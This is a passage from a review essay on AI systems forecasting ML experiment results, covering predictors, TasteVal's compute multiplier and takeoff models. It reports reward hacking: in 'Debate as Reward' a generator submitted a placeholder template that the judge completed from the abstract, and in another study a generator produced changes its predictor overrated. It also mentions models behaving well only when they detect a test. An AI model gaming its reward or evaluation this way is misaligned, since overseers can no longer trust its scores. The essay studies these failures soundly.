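The improvement over the unguided agent is only just statistically significant. For both versions, a randomly chosen guided run beat an unguided one on the same task 59% of the time, with 95% intervals starting at 50.7% and 50.2%. Because the two versions did almost equally well on this measure, the evidence that pilots beat reading in the full search is weaker than the averages suggest. The accuracy on the 1,000 pairs is stronger evidence for pilots.

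Among the shortcuts used in the pilots, training on a subset of the data and removing the learning-rate schedule made the comparisons less reliable. The schedule changes the size of the training steps over time, and removing it mattered because it was often part of what made a candidate good.

### The confidence cliff

A predictor may also become less useful as the search goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public logs of an agent that tries to improve the code behind published papers. In the agent's first two attempts on a task, 70% of its changes helped. From the sixth attempt on, only 43% did, and the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

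Ji and Ding built 366 pairs of changes from 39 of these tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same version of the program, but only one had worked. In the other 70, both had worked, and the task was to predict which had helped more. Three language models judged each pair in both orders and abstained if their answer changed. "Coverage" in their results is therefore the share of pairs judged the same way in both orders, and "selective accuracy" is the accuracy on those pairs.

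When the program had few earlier successful changes, the models were right on 82.8% of the pairs they answered consistently. Once it had accumulated three or more, their accuracy on such pairs fell to 56.9%, little better than guessing, while the share of pairs they answered consistently rose from 76% to 85%. Ji and Ding call this the confidence cliff.

They then gave the models records of earlier attempts on the same task. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

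| Past attempts shown, late pairs | Consistency | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 56.9% | 56% |
| Full history | 80% | 70.8% | 67% |
| The agent's reflections on its attempts | 90% | 74.1% | 72% |
| Summary of the history | 78% | 80.9% | 74% |
| Similar attempts only | 77% | 83.5% | 76% |

For the last row, a small program measured how similar each earlier attempt's description was to the proposed change. The prompt included one line for each attempt above a fixed similarity threshold, giving the change and whether it had worked. Adding the recorded reason for a failure lowered accuracy to 80.6%, perhaps because the agent's explanations of its own failures were often wrong.

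The overall and early figures imply that late pairs make up about a fifth of the set, or roughly 70 pairs, which is too few for the 2.6-point difference between the summary and the similar attempts to mean much. The 26-point fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but late changes may be harder to judge, and Ji and Ding acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to early or late positions at random. The late labels can't be mostly noise, even though an average gain of 0.3% is close to training noise, because memory couldn't have brought accuracy back to 83.5% if they were.

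Rehearse, the system they built from this, proposes five changes, compares every pair in both orders with the similar past attempts attached, and runs the winner. They tested it on nanochat, a small program for training a language model from scratch, with 100 half-hour experiments per run and five runs per method. Their design separates the effects of proposing more ideas, choosing among them and remembering:

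| Method | Improvement over the starting program |
|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose five and run the predicted best | 8.4% |
| The same, with similar past attempts | 10.7% |

Generating more proposals helped only when the loop also selected among them, and selection with memory worked better than selection alone. Rehearse also did better in two other loops, matching the ordinary loop's final performance after 54 experiments on image classification and 63 on time-series forecasting. It finished ahead in nine of the ten pairs of runs. Each loop used a different model, so the result doesn't depend on a single model, but five runs per method is a small sample.

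### Learning from other experiments

Rehearse keeps a record of only the current search. Wang and colleagues, at Amazon, asked whether a larger archive helps, and whether experience with one program helps with another. They used the 2,653 experiments mentioned earlier, which cover nine research settings. Each setting has a fixed model, data, budget and starting recipe. Each experiment changes something in the recipe, from a single number to the whole optimizer (the algorithm that updates a model's weights).

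The predictor, called a "research world model", is Claude Opus 5 with a long prompt that describes the setting and the proposed change and lists past experiments with their measured gains. The model has not been trained on this task. For each prediction, it reads the list again and estimates the gain from the proposed change.

Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For comparison, they included a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the results of the most similar past experiments.

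| Setting | Past experiments | Nearest neighbours | Model alone | Model with past experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small OLMo3 model | 320 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics | 180 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 457 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
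| Average | | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

If forecasts and results are jointly normal, an increase in their correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 raises accuracy on random pairs from about 67% to 79%. That is similar to what Foster and colleagues achieved with five minutes of pilot experiments, but using the archive requires no new runs.

Access to past experiments improved predictions much more than extra reasoning did. In the OLMo3 setting, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past experiments at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. Across 13 models, the weakest with past experiments (0.64) slightly beat the strongest without them (0.62). A lab that wants better forecasts should therefore probably keep good records of its experiments, including failures, before paying for more reasoning.

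The OLMo3 results probably overstate how useful the archive is, though. Nearest neighbours alone reached 0.78 there, so many of the test changes must have resembled changes in the archive. The archive would help less with a really new idea, which has no close neighbours.

Using results from other settings is a harder test. For each of five pretraining settings, Wang and colleagues gave the model 244 experiments from the other four. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. This gain was smaller, but it appeared in all five settings. The nearest-neighbour method averaged only 0.36.

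One of the nearest-neighbour method's failures involved Muon, a recent optimizer. Switching to something like Muon had mostly helped in the other settings, so the method predicted that a Muon variant would improve nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). The variant made nanochat worse by 0.036. The past results were accurate, but they came from replacing a weaker optimizer, and nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon. Opus 5 without any past experiments predicted that the variant would make nanochat worse by 0.035.

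The better forecasts also led to better choices. When the model picked three of 16 candidates in the OLMo3 setting, the best of its picks was on average 0.0007 bits per byte worse than the best candidate available. The gap was 0.0028 without the archive of past experiments and 0.0132 with random picks, so most of the improvement over random picks came from the model's general knowledge. The archive helped less in some other settings, and in the speed setting the nearest-neighbour method chose better than the model.

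In a longer test, each method chose three experiments in each of eight rounds, with 16 new candidates arriving every round. Using past experiments from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and using those from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The test was repeated five times in one setting, and each search had only 24 runs. A search with more runs would probably benefit less, because it would find more of the good candidates anyway.

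### Once a run has started

After an experiment begins, researchers often watch the first part of the training run and stop it if it looks bad. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can predict the rest of a run from its start. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real training runs. For each run, a model sees the first 20% of the curve, along with the settings, description and code, and forecasts the rest at eight points.

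A forecast's score is the fraction by which it reduces the error of repeating the last observed value, so 0 is no better than that and 1 is perfect. Language models add little on smooth loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program, which uses no information about the experiment beyond the observed values, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter scored 0.13. Opus 5 scored 0.31 on runs that individuals had posted online, which often had few measurements.

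As in Wang and colleagues' study, giving the models more information helped more than having them do more work. Adding the complete curves of three related runs cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Running the models as agents with a Python sandbox and literature search cost 2 to 18 times as much but changed the scores by at most 0.11.

To see what this saves, Zhao and colleagues replayed ten pretraining sweeps, which are sets of runs that differ in a few settings. They let every run in a sweep go to 20% of its budget and then continued only those with the best forecasts. Continuing $m$ of $n$ runs costs

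$$0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{m}{n}$$

of the full price, or 28% for one run out of ten. Continuing one run per sweep on GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast ended within 1% of the best final loss, measured against the range of losses in the sweep. Keeping the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark required continuing a quarter of them in one group of sweeps and half in the other to do as well. The forecasts therefore saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the training budget. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps they did no better than keeping the leaders.

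Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models in 36 pairs. One model in each pair had a code change that froze part of it after the first 20% of training, so the early curves couldn't reveal the change. Told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs. This result is less impressive than it looks because the change was the same in every pair, so a forecaster who knew that it hurts would get all 36 right.

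The models were poor at spotting runs that were about to fail. Shortly before a failure, the best model ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, every monitor missed more than half of the failures except an alarm on the same quantity that defined many of them. A lab can use such forecasts to decide which healthy runs to continue, but it still needs ordinary checks for crashes and divergence.

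### Good ideas that never run

Any filter will reject some good ideas, and these mistakes go unnoticed because the rejected ideas are never tested. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments that ran every candidate. Zheng and colleagues' predictor failed to rank the best program first in more than two-thirds of lists of five. Missing the best candidate doesn't always matter much, since the runner-up may be nearly as good. In the OLMo3 setting, the shortfall was 0.0007.

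Crude filters, such as avoiding any change that resembles a past failure, do worse. Ji and Ding tested a rule that always picked whichever of two changes was less like earlier failures. It was right on 52% of the pairs it could decide, and on 11 of 23 late pairs. In one nanochat run, lowering the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.2 to 0.15 had failed, but then raising it to 0.35 in three steps helped each time. A rule against changing weight decay would have blocked all three improvements. Of the changes that Rehearse kept, 87% belonged to families in which an earlier change had failed.

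Many researchers worry that a predictor would reject the rare idea that breaks with past practice. This is plausible because the predictor learns from past practice, but it has not yet been shown empirically. Studies of these predictors offer little evidence either way, because the ideas they test are typically modifications of working recipes. To test this, researchers would need to run unusual ideas that a predictor had rejected and compare their success rate with that of conventional ideas it had also rejected.

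### A narrower search

A search can also narrow until it keeps producing versions of the same few ideas, even without a bad predictor. In their work on automated execution, Si and colleagues trained an idea generator with reinforcement learning on real measured results. The average result improved, but the best result in each round of training didn't. By the end, the generator had largely settled on two safe ideas that are easy to implement: swapping one standard normalisation layer for another and averaging the model's weights over time. It also learned to avoid complicated ideas, probably because ideas with longer reasoning behind them more often failed to run.

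Rewarding average performance favours safe ideas, but a lab usually cares more about its best idea. Replacing measured results with predictions would probably strengthen this bias, because predictions are less spread out than real results and so give a risky idea less reward when it succeeds. Nobody has yet directly compared how varied the ideas stay when the reward comes from predictions rather than measured results.

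Choosing from a longer list doesn't have to narrow the search in this way. ForeAgent considered more programs than the agent it was built on, and its generator didn't change in response to the predictor. The search is more likely to narrow when the generator learns from the predictions.

### Training on predictions

Predictions can replace real experimental results as the reward for training a model to propose research ideas, which avoids the expense of running every experiment. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculate that a typical course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 evaluated proposals. At 45 chip-hours each, that would take over a million chip-hours and cost more than \$16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6 Sol read 100 real experiments and predict how much each new proposal would improve a small language model, then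 trained Qwen3.8-27B to write proposals that got high predictions.

With the 100 experiments fixed, the predictor correctly ranked 72% of pairs of the generator's proposals early in training. By step 128 its accuracy had fallen to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A proposal can get a high forecast because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, and training rewards both equally. As overrated proposals accumulate, a higher forecast increasingly indicates a larger overestimate. For example, the predictor expected one change to nanochat's optimizer to improve results by about 0.7 to 1.25 on Lin and colleagues' normalised scale, but the change worsened them by 1.46. Its share of the generator's nanochat proposals still rose from 30% to 79% by step 64.

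The remedy is to pause training at intervals, run the proposals with the highest forecasts, and add the measured results to the predictor's prompt. After the first check, the bad optimizer change fell to 8% of proposals. Accuracy at step 128 was 61% instead of 37%. With 200 real experiments in total, the generator's proposals improved the held-out pretraining tasks by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, while the untrained generator's proposals made them worse by 0.008. Running the extra 100 experiments on random proposals before training began instead gave an improvement of 0.015, so the gain from choosing them well was fairly modest at that stage.

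Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, found a similar pattern in agents that write whole programs for machine learning competitions. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained only on predicted scores reached the 16th percentile of human leaderboards on average, compared with the 19th for one trained on real scores and the 10th before training. Actually running about a tenth of the programs raised this to the 22nd percentile and took less than a third of the computing time of training on real scores. To get this result, they used the real scores to correct the predictions and also gave the real scores more weight in training. Mixing in the real scores without these steps reached only the 17th percentile.

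Their correction fits a curve that maps predicted scores to real ones and never slopes downwards. It can shrink forecasts that are too high, but it can't reverse a wrong order, so it wouldn't have fixed a predictor that ranked only 37% of pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues' method can correct the order because the new results change the predictions for similar proposals.

A generator may also learn to raise its score without improving its ideas. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), the judge compared generated ideas with the abstract of a real paper. After about six rounds of training, the average reward climbed from near zero to nearly the maximum. The generator had learned to submit a template with a placeholder instead of an idea, and the judge filled in the idea from the abstract and gave it full marks. The researchers found this only by reading the top-scoring outputs. A predictor that reads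 free text could be exploited in a similar way, although this judge was checking for a match, not predicting a result.

In *TIGER* (2026), a separate model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, so that persuasive writing alone can't raise the score. This wouldn't have helped with the bad optimizer change, which the predictor overrated because of its content.

If a lab runs only the proposals with the highest forecasts, it can find ideas that the predictor overrates but not those it underrates, because they don't reach the top of the list. To find those, the lab has to run more than a handful of the rejected proposals. If ten rejects chosen at random all fail to beat the baseline, as many as a quarter of all the rejected ideas might still beat it. If thirty fail, the upper limit is about 10%.

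## What better prediction would mean for the pace of AI research

Reaching the same result with fewer experiments helps a lab about as much as buying more chips. Foster and colleagues' agent took about 15 hours to reach a given score when it used forecasts to choose its experiments, compared with 24 hours without them. That is equivalent to running on a chip 1.6 times as fast. Some forecasters think gains like this could greatly speed up AI research once AI systems do most of it.

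### From forecasts to faster research

Computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run. Even algorithms that save compute take compute to find, because researchers have to run experiments to develop and check them (Barnett, 2025). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and the company said the rise coincided with more available compute and wider use of its coding agent. Because both grew at the same time, it's unclear from the record which contributed more.

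It is unclear how strictly compute limits AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two estimates from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In the simpler one, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so a lab short of chips could compensate with more researchers, or with AI systems doing their work. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Forecasts are most valuable in that case, because they help a lab get more out of the chips it already has.

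The next premise is that a good forecast makes some experiments unnecessary. If a predictor can forecast a share $s$ of the experiments (measured by computing time) well enough to skip them, the same chips go

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as far. Skipping half the experiments is like doubling the number of chips, but a tenfold gain requires skipping 90%. Real predictors gain less than this, because some of the experiments they skip would have worked.

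Better prediction therefore has a similar effect to more computing power, though it works mainly by helping researchers choose which experiments to run. *You can't skip exploration* lists this choice as one of three things that determine how much research gets done, along with how many experiments people run and how much they learn from each.

The last premise is that AI systems with better judgement improve AI faster, including its judgement, which creates a feedback loop. An online comment, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, argues that each doubling of "research taste" might take less time than the one before. Research taste means the skills that determine how much a researcher learns per experiment. The comment estimates that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times as much of it as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains are almost the same, and infers that research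 taste could rise far above the human level.

The tenfold figure is a guess, and some of the difference between researchers surely comes from luck, colleagues and resources. The comment also seems too strong in suggesting that somebody with enough taste could work out the next design from old experiments alone, because there are few relevant results to reason from when a method is unlike anything anyone has tried.

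### Measuring the compute that judgement saves

The main measurement is TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026. It separates judgement from coding by giving the two jobs to different models. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and interprets the result, but can't run any code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment on one H100 and reports what happened.

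This separation only works if the Coder has no influence on the research. One monitoring model therefore rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports that contain advice or leak hidden test scores. The separation doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both jobs itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. They published another that they didn't use, in which the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection and measures how well the model predicts text in each language. Every attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

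For comparison, 24 experts directed the same Coder under the same budgets, with at least two experts on each task. They had research experience related to their tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task. This is a much more serious test of human judgement than Wen and colleagues' study, in which researchers spent nine minutes on each pair.

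The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the model and the expert need to reach the same score. Suppose the expert's final score after 40 hours is one that the model reaches after 20. The multiplier is then

$$\frac{40 \text{ hours}}{20 \text{ hours}} = 2.$$

If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the expert reached that score in 10 hours and the model took 40, the model's multiplier would be 0.25.

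Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It is probably more efficient than the best experts on these tasks, but its lead could be anywhere from slight to large. An average run cost \$282, while a human attempt cost \$9,123, mostly for salary.

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a multiplier of only 0.28. Since then, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any one model's score, because scores vary enormously between tasks but tend to move together across models. Leaving out the two newest models still gives a doubling time of about three months, but weakens the evidence for a sudden change in the trend.

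### Predicting 1,173 scores

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting on its own by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 finished experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four of the tasks. For each prediction, they gave the models the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same run, with their scores.

They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If the scores so far were 3.40, 3.30 and 3.36, the changes were 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. A forecast of 3.32 for an experiment that scores 3.28 is off by 0.04, so its scaled error is 0.5. To stop a few terrible forecasts from dominating, they capped the scaled error at 2.

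| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run's last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| Know the true average score of every experiment | 0.211 |

The last row is the noise floor, which is above zero because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. It leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement a description, so the real floor is somewhat higher and the models are somewhat closer to it than they appear.

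Models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor, and their error is around 0.41. Measured from the better of the two naive rules, they have closed a little over 40%. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted curve holds, models will close 90% of the gap in October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

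### Why did experiment design improve so much faster?

Part of the difference comes from the units, because the compute multiplier can keep doubling while the forecasting error can only fall towards a floor. A modest improvement in each choice can also add up over a run of 20 or more experiments, each building on the last.

The multiplier also rises quickly when the expert's progress is slow. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1.00. A model that ends at 0.95 gets a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 1.00 gets a multiplier of 1, so a 5% better final score doubles the multiplier.

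Something like this may have happened on TasteVal. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose roughly tenfold and final scores, measured from a weak starting solution, rose threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, but final scores rose only 1.6-fold. Over the whole period, final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. The higher multiplier does save chip time, but it doesn't mean that models' solutions are improving faster.

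Designing experiments also takes skills that the forecasting test doesn't measure, such as thinking of something worth trying. And a Researcher needs to judge whether an experiment is likely to beat the alternatives, or to reveal something useful if it fails, but it doesn't need to predict an exact score such as 3.28.

One variant of TasteVal gives weak evidence that forecasting helps. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle between experiments until either it had produced 200,000 tokens of thought and output or the current experiment had finished. Opus then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for cancelling the experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. It also searched the literature much more widely, so the predictions may have contributed little to any gain.

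TasteVal's three-month doubling is therefore poor evidence that models are rapidly getting better at prediction, because most of the gain seems to have come from elsewhere. The 2030 date is weak evidence too, because it is based on the assumption that nobody will find a quicker way to improve forecasts. In Wang and colleagues' study, an archive of past experiments greatly improved Opus 5's forecasts without a new model.

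### Putting the trend into forecasting models

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI systems might take over AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that automating coding eventually helps less and less, because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends mainly on research taste, which in this model includes choosing research directions as well as selecting and interpreting experiments.

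Let $S$ be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Each doubling of $S$ brings $m$ doublings of research taste, but also makes further progress harder by $\beta$ doublings. If the number of experiments stays fixed,

$$\text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; S^{\,m-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of $S$ makes growth about 7% faster if $m = 0.6$ and about 7% slower if $m = 0.4$. The model's developers call the case with $m = 0.6$ a taste-only singularity, because better judgement alone keeps accelerating progress until it approaches some limit.

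Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into this model. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. The settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, implied about 8 points. Replacing that one number had a large effect:

| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
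|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They warn that these are "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that it carries over from tasks on one chip to research at a frontier lab. It also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly.

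The settings are also out of date. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This estimate is better evidence than a simulation for the claim that AI is speeding up research. But it covers every use of AI in the lab, including coding, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better judgement.

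*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a second model, in which the result depends more visibly on what else AI can do. It derives a condition for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. By its estimates, research effort has to rise by about 15% for each point on the capability index, and a rough calculation puts the current rise below that. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that better experimental judgement would add about another 15% per point to the effective compute for experiments. If AI directs all the research, this is enough to meet the condition in most of the plausible settings. If a third of research spending still goes to humans, it is enough only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

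*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a similar limit. If $L$ is human research labour, $\alpha$ is AI's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is how easily one can replace the other, then research effort can't exceed

$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

however much effective compute there is. At the paper's value of $\sigma = 0.61$ and a capability of 0.5, the maximum is about six times what the researchers could do alone. Making AI more efficient stops helping at that point, until AI becomes capable of more of the work.

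### How far do TasteVal's tasks resemble frontier research?

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that can be scored with little noise, typically in under ten minutes. A frontier lab often has to decide from small experiments what will help a much larger model, and may not learn whether it was right for months. A predictor that does well on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks might do much worse on these decisions.

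The multiplier applies to experiments run one after another. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, so a lab can't assume it would need only half as many chips. Frontier labs run many experiments in parallel, which gives them fewer chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel work may grow even faster, but they haven't measured it.

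None of the progress on TasteVal came from an original idea, according to the model that Jaffe and Sherburn used to classify solutions. The model sorted 540 final submissions into tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of published parts, and solutions that changed the structure of a published part. It put none in the fourth category, solutions with a part that didn't exist in the literature. There were also none among about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones. If further gains require new ideas, the trend may slow.

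The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens this objection. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were combinations and 8% changed a published part. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for invention to be worthwhile, so TasteVal can't show whether models lack the ability to invent. But without inventions to judge, the test provides little evidence about the rare new method that changes a field.

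Models also handled noise worse than people did. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. On a noisier problem, a model that rarely does this could build on improvements that were only luck.

Choosing the problem is another separate skill. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the published research in broad direction but much less in concrete approach. A proposal that nobody published could still be good, so this comparison measures agreement with researchers more than judgement. At OpenAI, use of agents grew across the stages of research during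 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning.

### Training a model to predict experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* that AI systems could acquire good research taste by training to predict the results of experiments. A model can practise on tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, which is more than a person can, and it gets clear feedback from each result. A lab would then use the forecasts to estimate each experiment's value of information, or how much its result is likely to improve later decisions, and skip experiments whose results are nearly certain.

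Suppose a predictor gives one of two methods a 95% chance of being better. Running both would change a lab's choice only 5% of the time. If the predictor gives a 55% chance for another pair, running both would change the choice 45% of the time, so the lab should spend its compute on the second comparison if the stakes are similar. This approach works only if the predictor's confidence tracks its accuracy, which training on winners alone may not produce. Fine-tuning made Mule and colleagues' model more accurate but made its confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

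The data need not be very expensive. Wang and colleagues' experiments averaged 65 chip-hours each, so 10,000 experiments would take 650,000 chip-hours, or about \$1.6 million at TasteVal's price of \$2.50 per chip-hour. A large lab probably already has records of many such experiments.

Fine-tuning on past results improves prediction on similar comparisons, as it did for GPT-4.1. Greenblatt's proposal also requires the predictor to remain accurate as research moves to methods unlike its training examples. A predictor trained on last year's recipes may need results from new experiments to do so. Greenblatt thinks the approach is promising but has no strong view on how much it would speed up progress. A direct test would train a model on a lab's records and measure its compute multiplier before and after.

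### Research that has no score

This kind of training needs measured outcomes, which many safety questions lack, as Anthropic noted when it introduced TASTE. Testing whether a model is deceptive, for example, depends on working out what the model believes and intends.

The worry is that labs will train predictors where progress is easy to measure, which would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Forecasts could also affect which projects labs fund, because a project with a confident forecast of a three-point gain on a benchmark is easier to defend in a budget meeting than one that might reveal a problem nobody knows how to measure.

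Both safety and capabilities research include some work that is easy to measure and some that is hard to measure. Defences against jailbreaks have a score that researchers can predict like any other benchmark result, while some capabilities, such as giving good strategic advice, are hard to score. But safety probably has a larger share of questions without a usable metric, and a safety benchmark can mislead if a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

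The value of better prediction depends on whether judgement learned from clean metrics carries over to research without them. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the metric, and would probably have done worse without it too.

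Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the metric is hidden. Opus 5.0 also took a sensible approach, often building its own test set from public data that matched its prediction of the hidden one. This is mildly reassuring, but those tasks still had a score to predict. Someone studying whether a future system will deceive its developers may have no suitable data for building a test.

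Safety researchers could instead train predictors on expert preferences, but those preferences are expensive to collect. TASTE has 92 pairs, while Wen and colleagues had 6,000 for training alone.
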